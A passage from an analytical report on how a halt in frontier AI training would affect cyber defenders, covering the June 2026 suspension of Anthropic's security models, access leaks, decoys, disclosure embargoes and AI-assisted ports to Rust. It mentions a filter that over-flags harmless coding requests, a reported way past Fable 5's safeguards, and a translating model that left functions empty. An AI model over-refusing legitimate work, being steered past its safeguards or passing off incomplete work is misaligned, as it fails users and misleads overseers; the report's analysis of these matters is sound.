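A few projects already resemble the second part. ARPA-H, the health agency that co-sponsored the AI Cyber Challenge, is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch bugs in hospital equipment, and one team is building digital copies of whole hospitals for testing. Ee and Kraprayoon don't estimate what a national programme would cost or how many attacks it would prevent. But Theori's trouble signing up operators of critical infrastructure supports their diagnosis.

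A halt that everyone obeyed would make their plan more useful, because defenders would have more time to train staff and install tools before attackers had anything better. If attackers evaded the halt, the plan would be as urgent as it is now, and defenders would have to carry it out with older models.

### When defenders lost two models in June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after the Glasswing expansion, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. This was the nearest thing to a real test of defenders losing a model. Fable 5 was the public version, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 was the version for vetted organisations, with some of those safeguards removed.

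The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that the company disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Those affected included the National Security Agency, which was using the latest Mythos model. Anthropic's other models kept working.

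On 26 June the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Most users therefore went without the models for 19 days, and the first 100 or so organisations for about two weeks.

Security leaders objected at once. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter that nearly 150 of them had signed by 16 June. The letter said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", as quoted in The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers, which is premise 4 applied to a ban on use.

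None of these statements describes a specific bug that somebody couldn't find or a repair that had to wait. Nobody seems to have published a count of the work that defenders lost during the 19 days. Many of the critics run companies that sell security products, and some may have lost a tool they wanted to build on.

The letter itself gives a reason to think the immediate loss was small. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), its signatories say that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7 could reproduce the ability that worried the government. If so, the ban did little to stop attackers, but defenders could also have used those models for the same work. The signatories could reply that Mythos 5 had other, stronger abilities that no available substitute matched. The letter's two complaints, that the ban was pointless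 and that it disarmed defenders, are about different abilities.

Some defenders also kept a model close to the one they had lost. The order didn't cover the older Mythos Preview, and Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos confirmed that they still had it, according to OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order*. It was unclear how Anthropic decided which Glasswing members kept access, according to Outlook Business. Fable 5 had been public for only a few days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it.

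The 19 days are weak evidence of what defenders would lose in a training halt, which would leave them their existing tools but hold back the next ones.

The effects on Fable 5 lasted longer than the order. To satisfy the government, Anthropic added a filter that it says blocks the reported way around the safeguards more than 99% of the time. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Anthropic admitted that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the restored model scored 54.8% on a software engineering test, about 10 points lower than in June but still above Opus 4.8's 45.3%. The test measures general programming, not security work, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, complained that the new safeguards got in the way of defensive work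 too.

### If a halt also restricts use

Access to existing models can reduce the harm a halt does to defenders only if the government allows people to use them. The June order shows why a government might not. The government issued it because Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read a program's code and fix any flaws. People familiar with Amazon's report told Axios that the worry was the model's ability to write proofs of concept, which are small programs that demonstrate a bug. Defenders use them too.

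A government that halts training because models hack too well could have the same worry about every strong model already in use. Moussouris argued that any fix for the reported problem would make the model less useful to defenders. Governments also want defenders to use such models. In June, the cyber agencies of the United States and four allies urged organisations to build AI tools into their security work, according to CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*.

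Supporters of a halt could deal with much of this by writing terms that name the models defenders may keep using and set out what evidence a government needs before withdrawing one. Anthropic asked for something similar after the June order. It accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a legal process that is transparent and based on technical facts. Anthropic sells the models, so it has an obvious interest in making withdrawal difficult, but defenders would also benefit from knowing in advance which tools they could lose.

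### Diminishing returns from an old model

Even with guaranteed access, defenders will find fewer new bugs each time they search the same code with the same model. Suppose a program contains 60 easy bugs, each of which the model has a 50% chance of finding in one search, and 40 hard ones, each with a 5% chance. If the searches are independent, the first finds 32 bugs on average, the second 17 and the third nine. The tenth finds about 1.3, so each new bug takes about 24 times as much computing as in the first search. After those ten searches, about 24 hard bugs remain.

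The numbers are invented, but a large company that has already searched all its code would face this problem first. Elsewhere, most software has not yet had its first thorough search. Even Anthropic's large scan left out most open-source projects. Programmers also keep writing new code, which an old model can search as well as it could search earlier code. Wider access could therefore keep producing useful finds for years, mostly in software that nobody has examined closely.

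### Leaks and theft

Giving more organisations access also gives attackers more chances to steal it. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its account, through a stolen key or a dishonest employee. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 200 it is 87%, and with many thousands a leak is practically certain.

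Hardware keys and approved address lists lower the risk for each user. More importantly, if an attacker steals an account, the developer still runs the model on its own or a cloud provider's computers, so it can look for suspicious requests and close the account. It couldn't do this if the attacker had stolen the model's parameters. OpenAI's partner programme keeps attackers even further from the models by letting approved security firms build them into products and services without giving customers direct access.

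Monitoring has drawbacks, however. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, and says this has hurt it with customers. A bank may hesitate to let an outside company store code that could contain undiscovered bugs. Checking users also can't prevent every kind of harm. OpenAI warns that reducing a model's safeguards increases the risk that the model itself will misbehave, as well as the risk that people will misuse it. It recommends keeping work with such models separate from sensitive systems.

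If foreign open-weight models catch up during a halt, the case for restricting older American ones weakens. An attacker who can download an equally capable model has little reason to steal an account with access to a restricted one, so developers could open their older models to far more defenders with little added danger. If everyone obeys the halt, the restricted models stay ahead of anything criminals can download, and a leak would do more harm.

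### Who would keep old models running?

AI companies regularly withdraw old models. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5 Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, less than a year after it released GPT-5.5. It tells customers to switch to the most capable security model available to them. Losing a model does customers little harm while better ones keep arriving, but during a halt the withdrawn model might have no successor.

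During a halt, a company would have less reason to withdraw its best model, because it would have nothing better to sell. Customers would still pay for a useful tool, and the computers that had been training new models could run existing ones more cheaply or for more people. Older and specialised models are more likely to be withdrawn, since they need staff and computing power but may have only a few hundred customers. A company might also run out of money if investors who had been paying for the next model lost interest in the current one.

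Governments could make continued service a condition of the halt and pay for it where customers can't. Cloud providers could help, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft already offered Mythos Preview to Glasswing members through their own services. The agreements behind those services would have to stay in force if the developer went bankrupt, or defenders could lose the model as abruptly as they did under the June order.

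## Source code, monitoring data and advance notice as advantages defenders keep

An ageing model is more useful to someone who can give it information that attackers lack. The maker of the X-ray program has the source code and may receive crash reports from clinics. The clinics control their own networks, so they can set traps for intruders. If a friendly researcher finds a bug before attackers do, the maker also gets a few weeks' warning. None of this requires a new model, so supporters of a halt can argue that defenders would stay ahead with the models they already have.

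### Source code

For many programs, a compiler turns the source code into binary and removes most of the names and comments. In the source of the X-ray program, a model can read a value called "image size" and find that nothing checks it before the copying step. The binary shows only numbers moving between places in memory, so the model has to work out which one is the image size before it can find the missing check. With the source, the maker can also rebuild the program with extra checks for memory errors and try out a patch immediately.

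It is hard to say how much having source code helps defenders. The AI Cyber Challenge, Mozilla's work on Firefox and Anthropic's scan of open-source projects all searched source code, so they offer little evidence about how well AI finds flaws in binaries. The advantage may be large, since Trail of Bits had to build a new system to examine medical devices whose software came only in binary form.

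Attackers and defenders can both read the source code of open-source programs such as PHP and curl. Commercial products often contain open-source parts. The management interface of Palo Alto Networks' firewalls, for example, runs on PHP. In October 2026 attackers combined the PHP2Shell bugs with a Linux flaw to take full control of 24 of these firewalls, according to research that Hacktron summarised.

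Makers of closed software lose part of their advantage whenever they publish a patch, because attackers can compare the new binary with the old one. The comparison reveals only the bugs just fixed, so an attacker looking for an unknown bug still has to search the rest of the binary.

Attackers can also steal source code. Many companies store theirs in GitLab, a program for managing code. GitLab has detected attempts to exploit a flaw that it fixed on 12 October, and Hacktron warns that a successful attack could expose the stored code.

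Even defenders who study their own code may not act on what they learn. In 2024 a developer working for the PHP project noticed signs of one of the PHP2Shell flaws while fixing problems found in an outside audit. Nobody knew of a practical attack, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the project couldn't agree on which to use, according to @IT's Japanese report *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*. The flaw stayed in PHP for two more years, until researchers using AI tools showed that outsiders could use it to run commands on a server.

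### Monitoring data

Telemetry, the data that running software and networks send back to their maintainers, such as request logs and crash reports, can make up for some of an old model's weakness at searching for vulnerabilities. A failed attempt to exploit a memory error often crashes the program. The software's maker can then give the crash report and source code to an existing model. The report is evidence of a real fault, and it narrows the search by showing where the program failed, much as picking out the right function did for AISLE's small models.

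Monitoring data would also stay current during a halt, because it records what attackers are doing now, even if they are using better models than the defenders have.

Companies that serve many websites see the most attempted attacks. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the ten hours before the patch, tens of thousands within an hour of disclosure and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*. But attackers also learned from these attempts, and some changed their requests after seeing which ones Cloudflare's filters blocked.

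No company's monitoring data covers every attack. The security firm Wiz found no complete, successful PHP2Shell attack in its own data, though other researchers had reported the 24 firewalls. Even with logs, a victim may be unsure what happened. When attackers targeted the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, an operating system project, the project's staff found no evidence of a break-in but couldn't rule one out. They rebuilt the server and reset every password.

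Defenders also need to know which of their machines are vulnerable, and many struggled to find out. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 said version numbers were unreliable and scans from outside gave "misleading answers in both directions" (ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*). A week after disclosure, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 products that might contain the PHP bugs. It had confirmed that 218 were vulnerable and 144 were fixed, and was still investigating 354.

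Defenders who know a machine is vulnerable still have to repair it. In Wiz's data, the number of vulnerable machines on the internet fell by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations were still vulnerable. A small practice without security staff may keep few logs and has nobody to read them.

### Decoys and older defences

Intruders have to find their way around a network, and its owner can plant decoys there to catch them. A decoy might be a fake password or database file that no legitimate user has any reason to use, so using it sets off an alarm.

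The security company Horizon3 tested how 21 AI models from 10 providers react to decoys. Its white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), based on a study by its researchers Prinos, Brush and Denton, describes 10,962 attacker decisions by the models. Horizon3 compared these with those of 47 human red-teamers, professionals who attack systems to test their security. The models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time and the humans 37%, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*.

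Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, put the models' figure at 92% in a Horizon3-sponsored interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. He said the models often opened a decoy after noting that it might be a trap. He has also said that good decoys can make AI attackers "completely obsolete", but conceded that a capable attacker may recognise them. Horizon3 sells automated security testing and announced in August that it had raised $250 million, so it benefits from the attention such claims attract.

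The study also found that AI models can pursue a decoy and a real vulnerability at once, whereas a human who chases a decoy often misses a real vulnerability nearby. The security blog rud.is (2026) concludes that decoys no longer distract attackers much, but cautions that the test was deliberately narrow. Decoys can still raise the alarm, but this helps only defenders who can respond quickly, since the agents in the PaperCut campaign broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

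Researchers outside Horizon3 are trying to make decoys do more than detect attackers. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky) describes decoys that exploit language models' biases and limited memory to mislead an AI attacker or trap it in a loop. Tracebit (2026), a company that sells decoys, is exploring ways to waste an attacker's time and money because it doubts that fast detection alone will be enough as AI attackers improve.

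A halt might not preserve the advantage defenders get from decoys. *Rouxii* (2026) reports an experiment in which the effect of decoys on AI attackers depended sharply on whether the attackers expected deception. The models were the same in both cases, so attackers could become warier without a newer model.

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, thinks defenders can manage without AI. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), he points out that the fastest attacks are old. In 1988, the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003, SQL Slammer doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins argues that established defences can stop even the fastest attacks without AI.

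Some of the evidence supports him. A web firewall stopped at least one of the PaperCut attacks. Address space layout randomisation, an older protection that changes where a program keeps its code and data each time it starts, made PHP2Shell harder to exploit. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security told TechRadar that it was partly why most of the published exploits didn't work reliably. Open-weight models failed Hacktron's exploit test, and if they stop improving, the protection may keep working for longer against attackers who use them.

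But established defences help only where organisations have set them up. In November 2026 an attacker added malicious code to scripts that the company Optimizely supplies to other organisations' websites. A content security policy, which tells the browser where a page may load scripts from, can prevent such attacks. Of the 178 affected organisations, 68 had no such policy, 50 had one that let the code through, and only 24 had one that blocked it, according to Hackaday.

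Hutchins's argument is also mainly about speed. A better model might find bugs that nobody else knows about, and older defences can limit what an attacker does with such a bug but can't remove it. In a halt, defenders would still lose the chance to find and fix those bugs with a better model.

### What an embargo buys

Coordinated disclosure usually gives a software maker 90 days to fix a reported flaw before the finder publishes it, a convention that Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, helped to establish. The threat of publication keeps the maker from ignoring the report. From 2021, if the maker met the deadline, Project Zero waited until 30 days after the patch to publish the details, so that users had time to install it.

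An embargo can also give other companies time to prepare. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes an "upstream patch gap" in which the original maker of a piece of software has a fix but the products that include the software don't. Before the PHP2Shell patches came out, the PHP project sent them to the organisations that package PHP for Linux users. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Cloudflare had already set up filters for the known attacks and offered them to all its customers, including those on free plans. Customers could get some protection this way before they installed the patch.

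The fixes for Brotli took longer to spread. The Brotli and Node.js developers released patched versions on 21 October. Microsoft updated .NET four days later, and Amazon's affected cloud services were due to finish updating on 30 and 31 October. By then, CISA had listed the flaw as exploited.

The 90-day convention assumes that the finder is probably alone, that anyone else who finds the bug will take their time, that the maker has a comfortable head start, and that attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit, according to the security analyst Himanshu Anand, cited in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Anand thinks AI has undermined all four assumptions. He once reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks.

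The risk during an embargo depends on its length and on how often other people find the same bug:

*chance that somebody else finds it = 1 − (1 − yearly rate)^(days ÷ 365)*

If the chance that someone else finds the same vulnerability within a year is 20%, the top of one 2017 estimate, the chance that they find it during a 90-day embargo is about 5%. If AI has raised the yearly chance to 80%, the 90-day chance is about 33%, and shortening the embargo to 30 days would reduce it to about 12%.

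### How the PHP embargo failed

The PHP2Shell embargo lasted 71 days. The security firm Calif reported the more serious form of the 2024 flaw on 11 August 2026, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. Wiz and OpenAI later found other ways to attack it. The PHP project made the repair its top priority and planned to release patches on 22 October.

Amazon's decoy servers recorded the early attempt on 17 October. It came through an anonymising network, and Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the bugs. Somebody may have leaked the information, or the attacker may have found the bugs independently. Either way, the embargo had failed to keep the bugs from attackers.

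The public leak began three days later, when the bugs' catalogue numbers appeared on a forum and on social media. One of the people who posted them apologised and said a contact had told them there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. The posts contained no technical details, but the PHP project brought the release forward by a day. That evening, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. The firm deleted it, but copies had already spread.

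The next morning, the software security company Chainguard published software containing the patches more than six hours before the agreed time. It had received them in advance so that it could prepare. In the account summarised by Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), the PHP Foundation complained that the early release let attackers study the fix while most users had nothing to install. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that he had consulted other researchers first and had told the group immediately afterwards.

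The Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and Australia's cybersecurity agency took websites offline as a precaution. About three weeks later, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The failed embargo seems to have done less damage than many people feared, partly because the bugs are hard to exploit, and a simpler bug could have done much more.

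Other embargoes have failed too. In spring 2026, researchers agreed to keep a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag secret for five days, but others independently found and published the same type of flaw within hours. No Linux distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. In November, a leak forced early disclosure of another bug that Calif had found, this one in Java.

### Shorter deadlines

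In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines. The table shows how many days a maker will get before the details become public.

| From | Project Zero | Anthropic, high-severity and critical bugs | Anthropic, other bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 January 2027 | 90 | 30 | 45 |
| 2 February 2027 | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| 3 January 2028 | 30 | 30 | 45 |

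Project Zero has also dropped the extra 30 days it waited after a patch before publishing details. Attackers can work out a bug from its patch almost at once, so the team thinks the delay gave users a false sense of secrecy (Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026)). Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, down from 45, and will agree separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure (Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*).

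A shorter deadline protects users only if makers meet it, because otherwise publication reveals an unpatched bug to every attacker. A 30-day deadline for the first PHP report would have expired on 10 September, about six weeks before the patch came out. Makers told Project Zero that a sudden change might expose unfixed bugs, push them to repair Project Zero's finds ahead of more serious ones, or lead some of them to stop trying. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Hutchins's warning that maintainers would "burn out and give up". Experts and US officials also suspect that rushed patches caused a recent series of outages at airlines and banks, according to a Reuters report cited by Hackaday.

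Models that find the same bugs and read patches quickly already exist, and more people would learn to use them during a training halt, so a halt would not restore the old 90 days of relative safety. Open-source maintainers would suffer most from shorter notice because many already can't keep up with reports.

### Which advantages would last

Defenders would probably keep the advantage of monitoring data and control over their own networks longest, because attackers can't get these just by using a better model. Decoys are an exception, since attackers can learn to expect them. Makers of closed software would also remain the only people who can readily repair it, but keeping their source code secret would protect them less as attackers got better at reading compiled code. Attackers would improve slowly if everyone obeyed the halt, and faster if they kept training models themselves. Embargoes,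 which give defenders advance notice of vulnerabilities before they are made public, have already lost much of their value.

The advantages that fade are mostly those that help defenders fix a bug before anyone exploits it. Telemetry and older defences mainly detect and contain attacks. If a halt lasted a long time and attackers evaded it, defenders would therefore have to rely more on containment, which a bank can manage far better than a dental practice.

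## Memory-safe languages and secure design as substitutes for bug hunting

Software makers can write programs in a way that rules out whole classes of bug, rather than relying on containment or finding the bugs one by one. Suppose the X-ray program still has three bugs that only the next model would find, and two of them are memory-handling mistakes. The maker could remove both by rewriting the program in a language that prevents such mistakes. Attackers who evaded a halt and trained a better model would then find only the third.

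### Writing past the end of a buffer

Dan Wallach manages research on this problem at DARPA, the agency behind the AI Cyber Challenge. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (2026), he gives the example of a short program in the language C that checks a password. The program sets aside eight bytes of memory, called a buffer, for what the user types. It also keeps a number that starts at 0 and becomes 1 if the password is right. The table shows what happens if the number sits directly after the buffer.

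| What the user types | Eight-byte buffer | Number after it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | 0 | Refused |
| aaaaaaaaaaaa | aaaaaaaa | aaaa | Let in |

C copies the text without checking that it fits. The last four letters overwrite the number, which is then no longer 0, so the program behaves as if the password had been correct. The X-ray program has the same flaw because it uses the size stated in an image without checking it.

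Wallach had Google's Gemini model translate the program into Rust, a memory-safe language. The Rust version allocates as much memory as the text needs, so it rejects a long wrong password like any other. If a programmer uses a fixed-size buffer instead, Rust checks each write and stops the program if a write would go past the end. Rust's compiler also rejects code that might use memory after releasing it, another common error.

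Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe" to do things the compiler can't check, such as calling a C library or controlling hardware. Mistakes in that code can still corrupt memory.

According to Wallach, roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows involve memory errors. Preventing these errors would therefore eliminate more than half of the vulnerabilities in such software, including some that no current model can find.

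### Google's results with Android

The best evidence that this approach works comes from Google's Android operating system. In 2019, memory errors made up more than 70% of Android's vulnerabilities. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share didn't shrink just because other bugs became more common.

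Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, estimates that Android's Rust code has about 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 for its C and C++ code. The Rust estimate is based on a single bug in about 5 million lines, which Google fixed before release. People have also had much longer to find bugs in the older code. But even if the Rust code contained 50 times as many memory vulnerabilities as Google has found, it would have a hundredth as many per line as the C and C++ code.

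Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in Rust and leaving most of the old code alone. Memory errors fell even while the amount of C and C++ was still growing. Google (2024) explains that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and that their number in a given body of code declines exponentially:

*memory errors left after t years = N × 2^(−t/h)*

Suppose a program has 1,000 memory errors with a half-life of two years, meaning that half of the remaining errors disappear every two years. If all new code is memory-safe, 500 are left after two years and 125 after six. If programmers instead keep adding about 350 memory errors a year, the total stays near 1,000.

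But errors disappear from old code mostly because people find and fix them, so the half-life partly measures how hard people have looked. Old code may contain many more bugs that people have missed but AI models can find, like the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. In November 2026 Google patched a critical buffer overflow in C++ code that makes preview images on Android phones. An attacker could use it to take over a phone without its owner doing anything. The file containing the flaw dates from 2017, though nobody has established when the flaw entered it (Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026)). Makers that switch to Rust for new code would therefore still need to search their old code with existing models during a halt.

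Switching to Rust need not slow programmers down. Vander Stoep reports that Google's Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than its C++ changes, and that Google rolls back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. But Google's programmers had several years to learn the language, and a small company would start without that experience.

### Translating old code with existing models

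A maker could also rewrite its old code in a memory-safe language, which would remove the memory errors without anyone finding them first. Rewriting by hand is too expensive for most makers. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. Older tools that translate C into Rust are cheap, but the code they produce keeps C's dangers. One tool turned a three-line program that prints a greeting into dozens of lines, most of them unsafe.

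DARPA argues that bug-finding tools are not enough. In June 2025 it started TRACTOR, a programme to automatically translate C into Rust as good as a skilled programmer would write. Wallach manages the programme, and six teams are taking different approaches.

*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026), from Intel's team, describes a harness that splits a C program into small parts, such as single functions, and has an AI model translate them one at a time. The compiler rejects any unsafe code, and the model tries again. The team tested the harness on 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines each. Claude Sonnet 4.6's translations passed every test for 73 projects, or 75 when the harness ran the tests during translation and retried the failures. With the same change, GPT-5.4 improved from 63 to 70. Both models were well behind the best available by then.

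Intel's team also translated about 112,000 lines of C from a program based on libgit2, a library for tracking changes to source code, at a cost of about $2,500. They used no tests, to see how easily a person could repair the result. The Rust version compiled and contained no unsafe code, but some commands crashed immediately. The model had left several functions empty, which the compiler cannot detect. The team then got the program to pass its official benchmark with about eight hours of human work and $6.50 of further AI use.

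In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust. He had created Bun in Zig, which leaves most memory handling to the programmer, as C does. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that translating all 535,496 lines took 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so the company benefits when the project makes its model look good.

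Sumner first had the model write a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust and work out how long the program needs each piece of data. Up to 64 copies of the model then worked at once. One copy translated a file, and at least two others checked it for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning. The copies kept fixing the code until Bun passed all its existing tests, which include more than a million checks. This would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents a line. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

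The port also introduced 19 faults that Sumner knew of by July, all of which his team had fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Rust leaves certain checks, and any code inside them, out of the finished program, which stopped part of Bun's development server from updating properly.

The port to Rust made another of the 19 faults less dangerous. The Zig code could make Bun write one item past the end of a list, and the model copied this mistake into Rust. When users' projects triggered it, Rust stopped the program instead of letting it damage memory. An attacker might cause such a crash deliberately, but it doesn't let them take control of the computer.

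Testing and repairs took much longer than the translation. The first stable Rust version came out on 20 August, more than three months after Sumner merged the port (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*). Piirainen, a long-standing user, complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* about repeatedly missed release dates and more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. A later release fixed another 166 problems (Sumner, 2026, *Bun v1.4.3*), but it is unclear how many came from the port.

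Some outside users have been happier. Prisma, a company that hosts applications, found that Bun's Rust version fixed memory leaks and connection failures it had seen under real load. This is evidence of better reliability, which isn't the same as better security. Bun also isn't completely memory-safe, because about 4% of its Rust code was unsafe in July and it still depends on large C and C++ libraries, including its JavaScript engine.

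Bun was also unusually easy to check because it had many tests that did not depend on the language it was written in, so Sumner could reuse them. Wallach points out that old programs often lack good tests, and that without a separate specification it is hard even to define an equivalent translation. Existing models can help by writing tests. Arvinte and Cornelius had Mythos Preview do this for 68 small C libraries. On average, the tests covered 88% of the branches, the different paths the code can take, and cost about $13 per library. But tests based on the old program's behaviour will also preserve its logical mistakes.

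Another drawback of a port is that it produces a lot of new code, and Google found most vulnerabilities in new code. The maker may remove old memory errors but introduce other kinds of mistakes, so it makes sense to start where memory errors do the most harm. Wallach recommends starting with parsers, the parts of a program that read files and messages from outside. He roughly estimates that hand-written parsers cause 80% of the publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Chrome's developers have already replaced their parsers for fonts and PNG images with Rust versions. The maker of the X-ray program could likewise port only the part that reads images, using a model that exists today.

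### Sandboxes, least privilege and proofs

Three other design methods also reduce the need to find every bug.

Sandboxing means running part of a program in a restricted environment, so that an attacker who takes over that part can't easily reach the rest of the computer. Chrome uses it to contain the damage from memory errors.

Least privilege means giving each program only the access it needs. Phones, for example, block an app from using the camera until the owner allows it. The makers of one supermarket refrigeration controller instead gave the program behind its web page full control of the device, so an attacker who could get that program to run a single command could do anything on the device. Hackaday reported that the controller belonged to one of four families that attackers had compromised when they forced refrigeration in around 700 French supermarkets to defrost.

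Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a precise specification requires. In 2009 the developers of seL4, a small operating system core, completed such a proof for its C code. Proofs take a lot of expert work, and they cover only what is in the specification. But a fairly simple program can check a proof, so an AI model that often makes mistakes could still produce trustworthy proofs. This would avoid much of the human checking that AI-written patches need, though someone would still have to write the right specification. Researchers at four universities have a $5 million TRACTOR award to develop tools for verifiable translation from C to Rust (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*).

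### Bugs that remain in safe code

AI bug hunting would still be useful if every program were memory-safe, because memory-safe programs can still have security flaws. Rustls, a library that encrypts internet connections, is written in Rust, but one release fixed four security flaws. One let an attacker make the library reserve up to a gigabyte of memory, and another could expose secret keys in log files. OpenAI had reported two of the four, according to Phoronix's *Rustls 0.23.46 Released With Four Security Fixes*.

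Sandboxes fail because of bad settings as well as bad code. GitLab's *Critical remote code execution in vm2, a widely used Node.js sandbox library* describes a sandbox that untrusted code could escape if a developer copied an example from the library's instructions. GitLab found the flaw with AI tools.

An intruder with a stolen password may not need a bug. The refrigeration controllers had a fixed master password, which would work just as well if their software were written in Rust.

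Safe code also relies on the software and hardware beneath it, which can fail. Java is memory-safe, but OpenJDK, its main open-source version, speeds up some common tasks with hand-written machine code that bypasses Java's usual checks. One of these tasks is decoding Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The Java bug that Calif disclosed in November 2026, after a leak, was a buffer overflow in this decoder.

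The decoder processes 64 bytes at a time. If the input ended in a short, malformed piece, the decoder calculated a negative output length and wrote 64 bytes where it should have written at most two. Java then correctly reported an error, but the decoder had already overwritten 62 bytes past the end of the buffer. Calif built a working exploit for this flaw. Several widely used web tools decode login details this way before checking them, so an attacker wouldn't need a valid password. The flaw affects only servers with certain recent Intel and AMD processors.

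Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs inside a sandbox, had a similar problem in October. Its developers wrote the compiler in Rust, but a memory-safe compiler can still produce faulty machine code. Two such flaws could have let a malicious program escape the sandbox. Wasmtime's maintainers rated both 9.9 out of 10 for severity but reported no attacks (The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026)). The risk is highest for companies that run other people's code.

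Wallach accepts that rewriting all C and C++ in safe Rust would not stop Spectre attacks, which read private memory by exploiting the way processors guess which instructions come next. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) covers a new version of Spectre that researchers made work against Firefox's JavaScript engine and a part of the Linux kernel, among other targets.

A flaw in a compiler or language runtime can endanger thousands of programs. But there are far fewer compilers and runtimes than programs, so defenders could focus their existing models on them during a halt. Fixing a flaw in OpenJDK, for example, would protect every Java program that runs on the fixed version.

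### How long the change would take

In a halt of about a year, software makers could port their most exposed parsers to memory-safe languages, and perhaps some whole programs that have good tests. Bun's port took about three and a half months from start to stable release, with a strong model and a creator who knew the code. Most makers would probably need longer. For everything else, defenders would still have to hunt for bugs with the models they had.

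Five years would make a much bigger difference. Memory errors fell from more than 70% of Android's vulnerabilities to less than 20% in about six years, and for most of that time its developers had no AI model that could translate a large program. Companies that actively maintain their software could probably match this during a long halt. That would make up for much of what they lost by not having better bug-finding models, since most of the memory errors those models would have found would be gone. They would still need to hunt for logic errors, which attackers would concentrate on. A halt would also slow the move to memory-safe languages somewhat, because newer models would probably translate code more reliably.

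Some equipment would take decades to move to memory-safe languages, or would never move. Arvinte and Cornelius explain that code that controls hardware directly can't be converted entirely to safe Rust, and that some devices may not support Rust. Many other devices no longer get any updates, including the 43.6% of active Android devices that run unsupported versions.

Users who patch slowly would benefit from a port to a memory-safe language even if the maker found no more bugs, because they would have fewer urgent patches to install afterwards. The small practice would still need its contractor to visit once to install the new version of the X-ray program.

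## Exemptions for defensive training and for narrow security models

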